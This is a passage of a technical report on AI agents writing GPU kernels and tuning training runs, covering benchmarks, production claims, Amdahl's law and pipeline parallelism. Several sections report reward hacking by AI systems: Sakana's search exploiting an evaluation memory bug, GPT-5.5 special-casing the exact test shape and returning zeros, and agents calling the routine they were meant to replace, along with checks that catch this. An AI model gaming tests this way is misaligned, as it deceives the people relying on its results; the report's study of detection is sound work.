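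Outside users tested the published kernels within days and could not confirm the speedups. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to a news report that Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reproduces, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the discrepancy to a subtle bug in Sakana's code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company then conceded its search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, the exploit let a kernel avoid the correctness check. This is a form of reward hacking, because a kernel that doesn't have to compute the right answer can score well by being almost arbitrarily fast.

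Most of the same researchers built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, later in 2025. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a hardened test in which language models also help to check the kernels. The paper cites a survey from the same year that found a similar weakness in KernelBench, where the correct answers might remain in memory that a kernel could read. The survey estimated that KernelBench overstated correctness on Level 1 by 31%.

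### KernelBench with a fairer baseline and hidden inputs

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published the most thorough re-examination of KernelBench in July 2026. They tested seven models on NVIDIA's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. For each problem, each model made five independent attempts to write a CUDA kernel from the PyTorch program, without compiler messages or timings. The fastest correct kernel counted.

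The study first changed the baseline. KernelBench's programs use 32-bit numbers, and by default PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on the chip's general-purpose circuits. One line of code switches on TF32, a mode that rounds the inputs to 19 bits and uses the tensor cores. TF32 can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast, with little loss of accuracy for neural networks. If the baseline doesn't use TF32, a kernel can look fast merely by switching it on.

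Zhang and colleagues also changed the inputs. KernelBench draws random numbers between 0 and 1, so none is negative. They tested every kernel on those numbers and on the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and rejected any kernel that failed on any of the four sets.

The negative numbers exposed the most extreme case. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the test's dimensions, 4,096 × 393,216. It ran a correct routine for any other dimensions, so a test with different shapes would not have caught it. The kernel's measured speedup of 374 over PyTorch was also suspicious. Reading and writing a tensor of this size takes at least 2.7 milliseconds at the H200's memory speed, so PyTorch would have had to take at least a second for the speedup to be real.

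GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 under the original rules to 0.88 under the new ones, and no model averaged more than 1 at any level.

| Model | Average speedup | Problems solved correctly | Faster than PyTorch | Less memory than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88× | 98.4% | 53.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80× | 90.7% | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61× | 89.9% | 39.7% | 54.3% |
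| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60× | 87.9% | 42.1% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57× | 94.3% | 40.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48× | 96.8% | 42.9% | 63.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47× | 93.5% | 40.9% | 61.9% |

GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on slightly more than half the problems, but its average speedup was below 1 because its slowdowns were larger than its gains. Its kernels increased peak memory use in 28% of cases, which can make a fast kernel unusable in a program that already fills the chip's memory. It saved memory on 82% of the single operations but only 36% of the complete networks.

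The effects of the two corrections differed by level. On Level 2, where matrix multiplication dominates, TF32 alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. On Level 1, the hidden inputs cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 accounted for the rest of the drop. The researchers also removed three Level 2 problems whose correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had exploited this by returning zeros, for speedups of 34, 71 and 235.

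Tightening the error tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 cut the share of Level 1 problems that GPT-5.5 solved from 99% to 83%, but raised its average speedup from 0.90 to 1.25. The kernels were the same in both cases. The tighter limit disqualified many that add up long rows of numbers, where rounding errors accumulate, and these tended to be slow.

Some exploits passed all of these checks. Two language models reviewed the code of the 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six as suspect. The researchers confirmed four of these as exploits. One kernel, by Kimi K2.6, was supposed to multiply a table of predictions by a list of targets and average the result. It matched the targets to rows instead of columns, but the average over a billion random entries came out almost the same. The verdict on GPT-5.5's kernel for running products is debatable. The kernel stopped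 as soon as the product reached zero and left the remaining results at zero. This is correct for any finite inputs, but the speedup of 4.3 depends on inputs whose product quickly reaches zero.

### How much the figure of 0.88 proves

The fall from 1.43 to 0.88 shows that the original baseline was too easy, but it's weaker evidence that the models can't beat PyTorch. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.90, 1.63 and 1.12 on the three levels, and five of the seven models exceeded 1 on Level 2. Large models mostly train in 16 bits or fewer, so these results are more relevant to training. But the models made more mistakes in this format, and GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5% of Level 2.

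Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the speed of the arithmetic. Multiplication takes half as long in 16 bits as in TF32, so the memory traffic that fusion removes makes up a larger share of the total time. But 16-bit numbers also take up half the memory, which should leave that share about the same.

One of the researchers' own examples suggests that some of the losses may also come from the models leaving the TF32 option off. In a chain of five operations, GPT-5.5 left the matrix multiplication to cuBLAS and fused the other four, which had taken about 0.15 of PyTorch's 0.95 milliseconds. The result had a speedup of 0.21 in 32-bit precision, so it took about 4.5 milliseconds. Poor fusion of such a small part could hardly explain that slowdown, but a multiplication without TF32 could. The models had received KernelBench's standard prompt, which was written for a baseline without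 TF32. The researchers acknowledge that their baseline penalizes kernels that call cuBLAS.

The test was otherwise lenient, because it compared the kernels with PyTorch's ordinary mode rather than torch.compile, which would have been harder to beat on Levels 2 and 3.

The study's main limit is that it excludes agents that revise their work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, showed in 2025 that results depend on how much computing a test lets a model use. Zhang and colleagues expect feedback would improve correctness and speed, as it did for ByteDance's CUDA Agent. They also expect many published KernelBench results would be very different under their rules, so CUDA Agent's average speedup of 2.11 times over torch.compile needs to be retested.

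### Agents against libraries and production kernels

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 minutes per operation and compared their kernels with three kinds of existing code. Of the 210 operations, 110 come from PyTorch, 50 from vLLM (a widely used program for serving language models) and 50 from cuBLAS. The agents had to write in Triton for NVIDIA's A100, which is two generations older than the B200. Each kernel had to be correct for many combinations of shape, number format and memory layout.

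The evaluator also checks for reward hacking. It runs the program once, replaces the Triton kernel with one that does nothing, and runs the program again. If the output is still correct, other code must have computed it. Together with a scan of the source code and a profiler, this check caught 13 programs among the single attempts and 30 among the sets of five. Some of them had called the function they were supposed to replace.

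| System and model | PyTorch operations | vLLM operations | cuBLAS operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90× (39% correct) | 0.76× (20%) | 0.49× (68%) |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.86× (92%) | 1.02× (68%) | 0.51× (94%) |
| AKO4all, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00× (91%) | 1.62× (64%) | 0.61× (84%) |
| AutoKernel, GLM-5.0 | 1.00× (87%) | 1.40× (42%) | 0.75× (66%) |
| Median of all 21 combinations | 0.83× (63%) | 1.24× (26%) | 0.53× (36%) |

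Feedback raised the overall share of correct kernels for Claude Opus 4.6 from 41% to 87% but did little to make them faster. AKO4all and AutoKernel, the agents that specialize in kernels, produced faster ones because they kept searching after they had a correct version. Their kernels still only matched PyTorch's speed and were much slower than cuBLAS. They were faster than vLLM's kernels, but only on the operations that the agents could solve. Zang and colleagues closely examined four combinations of agent and model and found 13 vLLM operations that none of the four solved, including some attention and mixture-of-experts kernels that are central to serving large models.

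For *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), Yang, Wang and other Alibaba engineers recorded which kernels ran on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators that served about 20 models. They built a test from 30 of these operations, in 440 shapes, and weighted each operation by its share of the running time. One attention kernel accounts for 36% of the weight, and the top five operations for 64%. The main tests used an unnamed non-NVIDIA accelerator, and the agents had to write in FlyDSL, a language that barely appears in their training data. This tests how well the agents can learn an unfamiliar language from reference material.

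No agent wrote faster kernels than the ones Alibaba already uses. On the median operation, Claude Opus 4.7's kernels ran at 0.99 times the speed of Alibaba's and GPT-5.5's at 0.85 times, while the other four agents' ranged from 0.12 to 0.33 times. Against torch.compile, Claude Opus 4.7's kernels were 2.3 times as fast and GPT-5.5's were 3.1 times as fast, which shows how much a result depends on the baseline.

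The weaker agents often passed without writing much kernel code. Qwen3.7-Max was correct on 84.8% of the shapes, but its programs spent only 43.8% of their running time in FlyDSL code and the rest in PyTorch functions and precompiled vendor kernels. Calling an existing routine is often the right decision in production, but when a model does this, its correctness score is a poor measure of how well it writes kernels.

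### The hardware's limit as a baseline

Software baselines change as PyTorch and the libraries improve. A more stable reference is the shortest time the chip could take to do the work, often called the speed of light. The evaluator counts the arithmetic the operation requires and the bytes it must move, divides each by the chip's peak rate for it, and takes the longer of the two times.

*SOLAR* (2026), a tool that calculates these theoretical limits automatically, found that PyTorch's ordinary mode takes on average 4.3 times as long as the limit on KernelBench's Level 1, 21.6 times as long on Level 2 and 54.6 times as long on Level 3. At the Level 2 average, a kernel with a speedup of 2 would still take about 11 times as long as the limit. No real kernel will reach these limits, because they assume perfect fusion and peak speed throughout.

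*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), the NVIDIA benchmark on which Amazon ran CompoundingKernel, builds its score on such limits. Its problems come from 124 AI models. The score for a kernel is

score = (t_base − t_limit) / (t + t_base − 2 × t_limit)

where t is the kernel's time, t_base the baseline's and t_limit the hardware limit. A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the limit scores 1. NVIDIA's own agent had a median score of 0.732, which means that it closed about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the limit. For CompoundingKernel, now among the leading entries, the average speedup of 4.40 would correspond to a score of 0.88 if the baseline took ten times as long as the limit.

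Alibaba's benchmark gives much lower values because it divides the limit directly by the kernel's time. GPT-5.5, the best of the six agents, reached 10.7% of the limit after weighting. Alibaba's production kernels are not close to the limit either. On the median operation, without weighting, GPT-5.5 reached 12.9% of the limit and 0.85 times the speed of the production kernel. The production kernels therefore probably reach only about 15% of the limit on a typical operation, although dividing one median by another is not exact.

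A hardware limit also applies only to one way of doing the calculation. In *D2K-BENCH*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found agent-written kernels that legitimately ran faster than the supposed limit, because they used an algorithm that needed less arithmetic than the PyTorch program from which the limit was calculated. The formula then gives scores above 1, or even negative ones, so Li and colleagues did not use it.

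### Can agents carry out an expert's design?

Li and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, wanted to know whether agents lack good ideas or the skill to implement them. They collected 26 tasks from attention, mixture-of-experts layers, quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits) and training, each with an expert's kernel for the B200. Agents attempted each task twice, with up to 350 turns per attempt. In one attempt, they received only the task. In the other, they also received a written explanation of the expert's algorithm, how data should move through the chip, and the low-level techniques, but none of the expert's code.

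One task comes from Muon, an optimizer that repeatedly transforms a gradient matrix, which might contain 4,096 × 11,008 numbers. The PyTorch program rewrites this large matrix in each of five steps. The expert's design combines the steps on square 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and applies the result to the large matrix only twice. The agent has to keep the square matrices up to date, rebuild them halfway through to limit rounding errors, and compute only one half of a symmetric matrix.

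Li and colleagues measured speed relative to the first correct kernels by Anthropic's Fable 5. The experts' kernels scored 2.33 on this scale. Dividing by 2.33 gives each model's speed relative to the experts:

| Model | Without the expert's design | With the expert's design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.15× | 1.43× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59× | 0.99× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56× | 0.86× |
| Kimi K3 | 0.50× | 0.59× |
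| GLM-5.3 | 0.51× | 0.58× |

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 failed on some tasks, for which they received a fixed low score. The others solved all 26 in both runs.

GPT-6 Astra is the only model here that beat the experts, and it did so without their help. Claude Opus 4.8 matched them only when given their design. Opus's model calls cost about $24 per task without the design and $32 with it, so an engineer who can explain a good idea may get an expert-level kernel for little money.

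The models differed more in their implementations than in their ideas. In separate runs, they wrote only a plan, and another language model graded it against the expert's. GPT-6 Astra's plans scored 73 out of 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 72, but GPT-6 Astra's kernels were twice as fast. Even when the models were given the full design, none of their code scored above 79 for implementing it, so all of them left parts of it out. The grader did not see the running times, and its scores are only a rough guide.

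The comparison with experts somewhat favors the agents. Each expert kernel had to handle every configuration of its task, while the agents could write a separate version for each shape and time it on the shapes used for scoring. Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead may come from this specialization. Specialized kernels are still useful in a training run, where the same shapes recur millions of times, but a general-purpose library can't rely on them.

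### Where agents win and where they fail

Agents do best on memory-bound work that existing software splits into several kernels. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, PyTorch used seven kernels for one version of GELU, an operation between the layers of a network. GPT-5.5 fused them into one kernel that was 8.5 times as fast and passed on all four sets of inputs. No expert had written a fused kernel for that exact program, so the agent didn't need to outdo an expert.

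Large matrix multiplications are much harder for agents, most of which can't yet keep the tensor cores supplied with data. The typical agent in the test by Zang and colleagues reached about half the speed of cuBLAS. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness when they separated operations by the amount of arithmetic per byte. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 20.7% of the hardware limit on the median memory-bound operation but only 0.9% on the median compute-bound one. GPT-5.5 led the weighted ranking because it reached 7.4% on the compute-bound operations.

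Kernels that combine 8-bit arithmetic with other operations often fail the tests. On Alibaba's 8-bit mixture-of-experts kernel, the six agents passed only 22% of them. Across all operations, 257 of the 683 failures were kernels that ran normally but returned wrong numbers, an error that only a careful check of the values can detect.

Skill at writing kernels for NVIDIA chips carries over poorly to other accelerators, even in the same programming language. Zang and colleagues tested AI-written kernels for 110 operations on six platforms. AutoKernel with GLM-5.0 solved 87% of the operations on NVIDIA's chip and 25% on one from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 stayed above 80% correct on all six platforms, but on one unnamed platform its kernels ran at 0.18 times the speed of the existing ones.

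Giving an agent expert reference material can close part of these gaps. Yang and colleagues built an agent with 298 files of reference kernels and 244 documents on optimization. In a small case study, its kernels ran faster than Alibaba's hand-tuned production kernels on both attention operations tested.

The failures on matrix multiplication, 8-bit kernels and unfamiliar chips appeared in tests of models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Of these studies, only Li and colleagues' includes GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how many of the weaknesses remain in the strongest current models.

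## From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

The time a faster kernel saves in a training run depends on how much of the run the kernel takes up. If a kernel accounts for 0.1% of the time, making it ten times faster shortens the run by less than 0.1%. Few sources report both the kernel's speedup and the whole model's, and in those that do, the whole model's is usually much smaller.

### Amdahl's law

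Suppose a run takes one unit of time and a kernel accounts for a share f of it. If the kernel becomes s times faster, its part shrinks from f to f/s, while the rest still takes 1 − f. The new time is (1 − f) + f/s, so

time saved = 1 − (1 − f) − f/s = f × (1 − 1/s)

The time a faster kernel can save is limited by the kernel's share of the training run, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a kernel takes 20% of the run, making it twice as fast shortens the run by 10%, making it ten times as fast shortens it by 18%, and no speedup can shorten it by more than 20%.

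Savings from different kernels add up. If ten kernels each take 5% of the run, making all ten 23% faster saves about 9%, while making one of them infinitely fast saves 5%. An agent that can modestly speed up many kernels may therefore be more useful than one that greatly speeds up a single kernel.

The law assumes that the rest of the run doesn't change, which isn't always true. Chips often compute and exchange data at the same time. If a kernel takes 5 milliseconds while an exchange alongside it takes 6, halving the kernel's time saves nothing. The law can also underestimate the time saved, as with Beam's normalization kernel, which was slowing training by blocking the exchange of data between chips. The law gives a good first estimate, but only timing the whole run can confirm it.

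### AlphaEvolve's 23% and 1%

AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini is a rare case with both numbers. The evolved rule for choosing tile sizes made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster on average, and Novikov and colleagues report a corresponding 1% reduction in Gemini's overall training time. Taking s as 1.23, Amdahl's law gives the kernel's share of the run:

f = 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%

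That share limits what any further work on the kernel could achieve.

| Kernel speedup | Training time saved, if f = 5.3% |
|---|---|
| 1.23× (AlphaEvolve's result) | 1.0% |
| 2× | 2.7% |
| 10× | 4.8% |
| Kernel takes no time | 5.3% |

The 5.3% is approximate. If the 1% is rounded, the true saving could be between 0.5 and 1.5%, which puts f between about 3 and 8%. The 23% is an average over many input shapes, and the white paper doesn't specify whether the average gives more weight to the shapes that take more time. It also doesn't specify whether engineers timed complete training runs or calculated the 1% from the kernel's share.

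Even a 1% saving is useful on a cluster of 10,000 chips, where it is equivalent to adding about 100 chips.

The alternative to a rule is autotuning, in which a program times many tile sizes for one input shape and keeps the fastest. Researchers have to stop and repeat the search whenever a shape changes, whereas a good rule gives them a fast kernel for any shape immediately. AlphaEvolve timed its candidate rules on real TPUs. The final test used shapes that were not part of the search, so the 23% speedup should largely hold for other new shapes. Google now uses the evolved rule in production.

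The same work would take engineers months according to the white paper, but weeks according to the public announcement by Novikov and colleagues. Both figures are the company's own estimates, and no team of engineers worked on the problem in parallel.

AlphaEvolve's other kernel result, the 32% faster attention kernel ("up to" 32.5% in the announcement), speeds up the use of a finished model (inference) rather than training. The kernel is part of a transformer (the standard design for language models) that Google runs on GPUs. It uses FlashAttention, a common method that avoids writing the full table of attention scores to main memory. AlphaEvolve also made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster, so the kernel and this code together became between 15% and 32% faster.

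Novikov and colleagues don't report how this affected the whole model's running time. If attention took 20% of that time, a 32% speedup would reduce the total by just under 5%.

### Fast alone, slow inside the model

Amdahl's law also assumes that the kernel keeps its speedup inside the model, which may not happen. *LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote a convolution layer, an operation common in image recognition. The new kernel was much faster than the original when timed alone, but it made the full network slower.

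The cause was the cache. In the isolated test, each kernel had to fetch its inputs from main memory, and the new one did this more efficiently. In the network, the previous layer had just produced those inputs, so they were still in the cache and the original kernel could already read them quickly. Amazon's CompoundingKernel empties the cache before each measurement, which stops leftover data from making a kernel look faster than it is but can create this mismatch between the isolated test and the network.

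A kernel may also contain a memory error that shows up only in the full model. If the kernel reads slightly past the end of an array, it may still pass an isolated test, because the neighboring memory often belongs to the same program and the read returns some value. In the full model, the same read can land in memory the program isn't allowed to access and crash the program.

Some kernels are fast in only one phase of a language model's work. In the first phase, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In the second, called decode, it generates its answer one token at a time, reusing stored results from earlier tokens. An attention kernel written to process many tokens together in prefill may not work for the single token at each decode step, so the program may have to fall back on the old code.

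Zeng and colleagues' agent system starts from a script that runs the actual model. It measures the share of time each module (a layer or part of a layer) takes in prefill and in decode, and weights the two phases by how often they occur. The weighted share is essentially f in Amdahl's law, and the system works on the modules where f is largest. It then puts each promising kernel into the model and keeps it only if the output is still correct and the whole model runs faster by a set margin.

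On ten language models, this made inference 3.91 times as fast on an A100 and 6.98 times as fast on an H100, as geometric means. The baseline was PyTorch's ordinary mode without further optimization, and the gains varied enormously:

| Model | Speedup on A100 | Speedup on H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1.79× | 1.92× |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.19× | 2.55× |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 1.24× | 7.55× |
| Mamba (2.8B) | 8.09× | 28.64× |
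| Mamba (130M) | 22.37× | 32.79× |

The four transformers in the test averaged only 2.2 and 2.5. Mamba and RecurrentGemma rely on a running summary of the text that they update token by token. PyTorch's ordinary mode, the baseline here, handles this badly, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. On the A100, the Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters took only 1.5 times as long as the one with 130 million, so most of the small model's time can't have gone into arithmetic. The larger model also ran slower on the H100 than on the older A100.

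The agent's kernels matched or beat experts' existing fast kernels for Mamba in several settings. They were competitive with expert attention kernels for some prompt and answer lengths and slower for others.

The same kernel can speed up different versions of a model by very different amounts. On the A100, the agent's kernel for RecurrentGemma's main recurrent operation was 6.85 times as fast as the original in an isolated test. The whole model became 1.83 times as fast in the version with 2 billion parameters and 1.24 times as fast in the version with 9 billion. If this kernel was the only change, and its speedup was the same in both versions, the operation had taken about 53% of the smaller model's original running time and 23% of the larger one's.

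All of these tests ran inference on a single GPU. The method may carry over to training, but training adds a backward pass and data exchange between chips, so these results can't be used to predict the speedup there.

### Gains reported from production

Meta uses an agent called KernelEvolve to write kernels for the models that choose advertisements on its platforms. In the blog post *KernelEvolve* (2026), Meta claims over 25% more training throughput for one such model on MTIA, its own accelerator, and over 60% more inference throughput for another, Andromeda, on NVIDIA GPUs.

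These gains are for whole models, so Amdahl's law gives the minimum share of the original running time that the replaced code took. With 25% more throughput, the same work takes 1/1.25, or 80%, of the time. The code that KernelEvolve replaced must therefore have taken at least 20% of the original training time, and more if its replacement takes any time. For Andromeda, the minimum share is about 38%.

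In the technical paper *KernelEvolve* (2025), individual kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch baselines. The largest gain was for the backward pass of a normalization step on MTIA. Preprocessing kernels, which turn raw data about users and advertisements into inputs for the model, ran 4 to 10 times as fast. A kernel for retrieval, which picks candidate advertisements from a large pool, ran only 1.25 times as fast.

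Meta's claimed training gain is far larger than Google's 1%, probably because Meta's starting code had more room for improvement. Google improved one kernel, and experts had already tuned its rule. Meta runs more than 1,500 ranking models on NVIDIA, AMD and its own accelerators. According to Meta's paper, a kernel for one platform takes an expert two to eight weeks, and new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months. No team could tune every kernel for every chip under those conditions. Meta reports that KernelEvolve reduces the work from weeks to hours.

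For some of these kernels, having a working version matters more than speed. Meta's advertising models use more than 200 preprocessing operations. If even one has no MTIA version, Meta may have to run the preprocessing on separate CPU servers. For one production model, this added 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to each request, when the total time allowed was less than 100 milliseconds. An adequate kernel for the missing operation would avoid this delay, so its benefit would be much larger than its share of the running time suggests.

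Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve on one of its largest transformer models. According to a May 2026 company post by Novikov and colleagues, this doubled the model's training speed and improved its quality. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes Klarna's engineers, who say the system tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried".

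AlphaEvolve therefore changed the model itself as well as the way the chips ran it. A new architecture may need less arithmetic for each training example, so throughput can double while MFU stays the same or falls. Klarna saves just as much computing either way, but the result isn't evidence that an agent could double the speed of a model whose design is fixed. Both posts promote a product that Google sells, and neither describes Klarna's hardware or how well tuned its original code was. According to the May post, AlphaEvolve also helped Schrödinger, which makes molecular simulation software, train and run its models of the forces between atoms roughly four times as fast.

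The next table converts these results into time saved as a share of the original time. The changed code must have taken at least that share.

| Result | Workload | Reported gain | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini (company claim) | Training | 1% less time | 1% |
| KernelEvolve, ads model on MTIA (company claim) | Training | Over 25% more throughput | Over 20% |
| AlphaEvolve, Klarna (company claim) | Training | Double the speed | 50% |
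| KernelEvolve, Andromeda (company claim) | Inference | Over 60% more throughput | Over 37% |
| LLM4LLM, Llama-2-13B on H100 | Inference | 1.92× | 48% |

Only the LLM4LLM result has a published baseline time and public code. Companies also choose which successes to announce, so the average project probably gains less than the announced ones.

### Why a 52-fold speedup doesn't carry over

Anthropic has reported a much larger number from a test it runs whenever it releases a model. Its researchers hand the new model a program that trains a small neural network, and the task is to cut the program's running time as far as it can. The new model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks as the original.

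Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

The task stays the same, so the test is good for comparing models. Mythos Preview's code ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's, a large improvement in 11 months. The comparison with people is less clear. Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work, but its article doesn't give a figure for what the same researcher would reach in a week, or how much time and compute the models had.

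Anthropic warns in a footnote that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speedup. If the required arithmetic, number format and hardware stay the same, starting code with an MFU of u can become at most 1/u times faster, because it would then be running at the chip's peak.

| MFU of the starting code | Largest possible speedup |
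|---|---|
| 1.9% | 52× |
| 20% | 5× |
| 40% | 2.5× |

On these assumptions, the code in Anthropic's test must have started below 2% of peak. Production code is much faster than that. For a run at 40% MFU on H100s, the largest possible speedup is only about 1.9-fold, because the chips can't hold their top clock rate under heavy load. Even at the 20% that NVIDIA measured across a group of its internal clusters, no agent could achieve a 52-fold speedup.

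Some of the 52 may have come from other sources. A model could switch to a number format with fewer bits, which raises the peak, or find a way to do less arithmetic, if the correctness checks allow it. Anthropic's article doesn't name the hardware or describe the starting code, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The easiest improvements also come first. Code that nobody has tuned may launch thousands of tiny kernels, leave the tensor cores unused or make the chip wait for data. Each fix can multiply the speed, and the gains compound, but each works only once. Experts have already made most of these fixes in the code for a large training run. The remaining gains tend to be smaller. At Google, for example, a long search for better tile sizes improved one kernel by 23% and the whole run by 1%. A large run also spends time exchanging data between thousands of chips, which training a small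 model doesn't require.

The test is probably a better guide to small research experiments, which often run on untuned code, but MFU still limits how much faster they can run.

Amdahl's law also applies to the engineering work. Suppose a kernel takes eight weeks to write and tune and two more to review and deploy. If an agent cuts the writing and tuning to a day, the kernel still takes more than two weeks to reach production. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review became a new bottleneck. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

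## Splitting training across many chips

Large models don't fit on one accelerator. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB in a 16-bit format, but an H100 has 80 GB of memory, which also has to hold gradients, activations and the optimizer's data during training. Engineers therefore divide the model and its training text among many chips, and how they do so largely determines how long the chips spend exchanging data or waiting for each other.

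### Four ways to divide the work

Data parallelism gives each chip, or each group of chips, a complete copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The copies combine their gradients once per step, and for the 70-billion-parameter model these gradients are 140 GB of 16-bit numbers. Much of this exchange can happen during the backward pass, because the gradients of the last layers are ready first. In a common variant, each chip stores only a slice of the model and collects each layer's parameters from the other chips just before using them. This saves memory but adds communication.

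Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among several chips. Each chip computes part of each multiplication, and the chips must combine their partial results before continuing. In the usual design they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so a model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges for each piece of the batch. Engineers normally keep these chips inside one machine, where the links are fastest.

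Pipeline parallelism assigns successive groups of layers, called stages, to different chips. Neighboring stages exchange only the activations at their boundary and the gradients of those activations, so slower links between machines are good enough. But a stage can't start until the previous one has sent it some output.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over many chips. If 64 chips share 256 experts, each chip holds four. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router chooses experts for every token, and the chips send the token to those experts and later send the results back. These exchanges can take as long as the computation. If the router favors a few experts, the chips that hold them work longer while the rest wait. *CUCo* (Varadharajan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) timed one layer of the DeepSeek-V3 model on two GPUs in different machines. On the GPU with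 less work, communication took up to 69% of the time.

Large runs combine these methods. With 8-way tensor parallelism, 16 pipeline stages and 8 copies of the model, a run uses 8 × 16 × 8 = 1,024 chips. For very long texts, engineers may also divide each text among several chips, which is called context or sequence parallelism.

### Idle time in a pipeline

If a batch went through the pipeline in one piece, only one stage would be working at any moment. Engineers therefore cut the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. Suppose a pipeline has p stages and m microbatches, and each stage needs one unit of time per microbatch. The last stage receives its first microbatch after p − 1 units and finishes its last one after m + p − 1. Every stage works for m of these units and waits for the other p − 1, so

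idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

The backward pass follows the same pattern in reverse, so the formula holds for both passes together. With 16 stages, the chips are idle for 15/79 of the time (19%) with 64 microbatches, and 15/271 (5.5%) with 256. Chips in real pipelines are usually idle for a larger share of the time, because some stages take longer than others and transfers take time.

The batch size limits the number of microbatches, since each copy of the model processes only its share of the batch:

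m = texts per batch / (copies of the model × texts per microbatch)

With a batch of 2,048 texts and one text per microbatch, the run on 1,024 chips has 8 copies of the model, and each copy gets 256 microbatches. If engineers add 24 copies to use 4,096 chips, each copy gets only 64 microbatches, and the idle share rises from 5.5% to 19%. Four times as many chips then train the model only about 3.4 times as fast, even if nothing else gets worse.

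A larger batch would help the pipeline, but it changes how the model learns, and beyond a certain size it adds little progress per step. Smaller microbatches would also help, but each must contain at least one text unless the chips also split up the texts, and small matrix multiplications use a chip inefficiently. If a stage did all its forward passes first, it would have to keep the activations of every microbatch in memory, so most schedules alternate between forward and backward passes.

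Engineers can also give each chip several smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model, called virtual stages. Using four per chip reduces idle time as much as using four times as many microbatches, so the run with 64 microbatches would again be idle 5.5% of the time. It also requires about four times as many transfers between stages.

### What the engineer searches through

An engineer setting up a run has to choose the parallel layout, the number of microbatches and the pipeline schedule. The engineer also decides which data exchanges between chips should overlap with arithmetic and how many of each chip's processors to reserve for them. If memory runs out, the run can recompute activations or keep the optimizer's data in the CPU's memory, but both slow training. The engineer also has to configure the compiler, the memory allocator and the communication library.

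These choices depend on each other. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes a coding agent that tunes training configurations by running them. In one search, the agent tuned the training of GLM-4.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 355 billion parameters, on 128 NVIDIA B200 chips. It first rearranged the experts so that tokens no longer travelled between machines, which made no difference. It then turned off tensor parallelism, and the model no longer fit in memory with either 8 or 16 pipeline stages. Full recomputation made it fit. This added work, but the chips had been idle between kernels anyway, and the new configuration was the fastest so far.

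When the agent later spread the experts across machines again, the run became about 38% slower. The exchange between machines had always taken time, but other delays had hidden it in the original slow configuration. An engineer who tested expert placement only at the start would have concluded that it didn't matter.

This search's final gain was 54.7%. Two other searches on the same model dropped the layout when it ran out of memory, and their gains were only 22.4% and 24.7%.

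### Why this is harder to automate than a kernel

Each trial takes a lot of compute. One benchmark run of the GLM-4.5 configuration took about 63 GPU-hours, roughly 2,500 times as much as an attempt by AutoKernel, the kernel agent by Jaber and Jaber, which needs about 90 seconds on one GPU. An evolutionary search with thousands of attempts is therefore impractical for most training runs.

The number of possible configurations is also large. Raina, Razaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop*, count on the order of 10,000 for a single model on 64 GPUs. Testing them all at 25 minutes each would occupy all 64 GPUs for almost six months. Most configurations are slow or don't fit in memory, and it is hard to predict which will fit. A run can crash because the memory estimate was off by 4 bytes per activation value.

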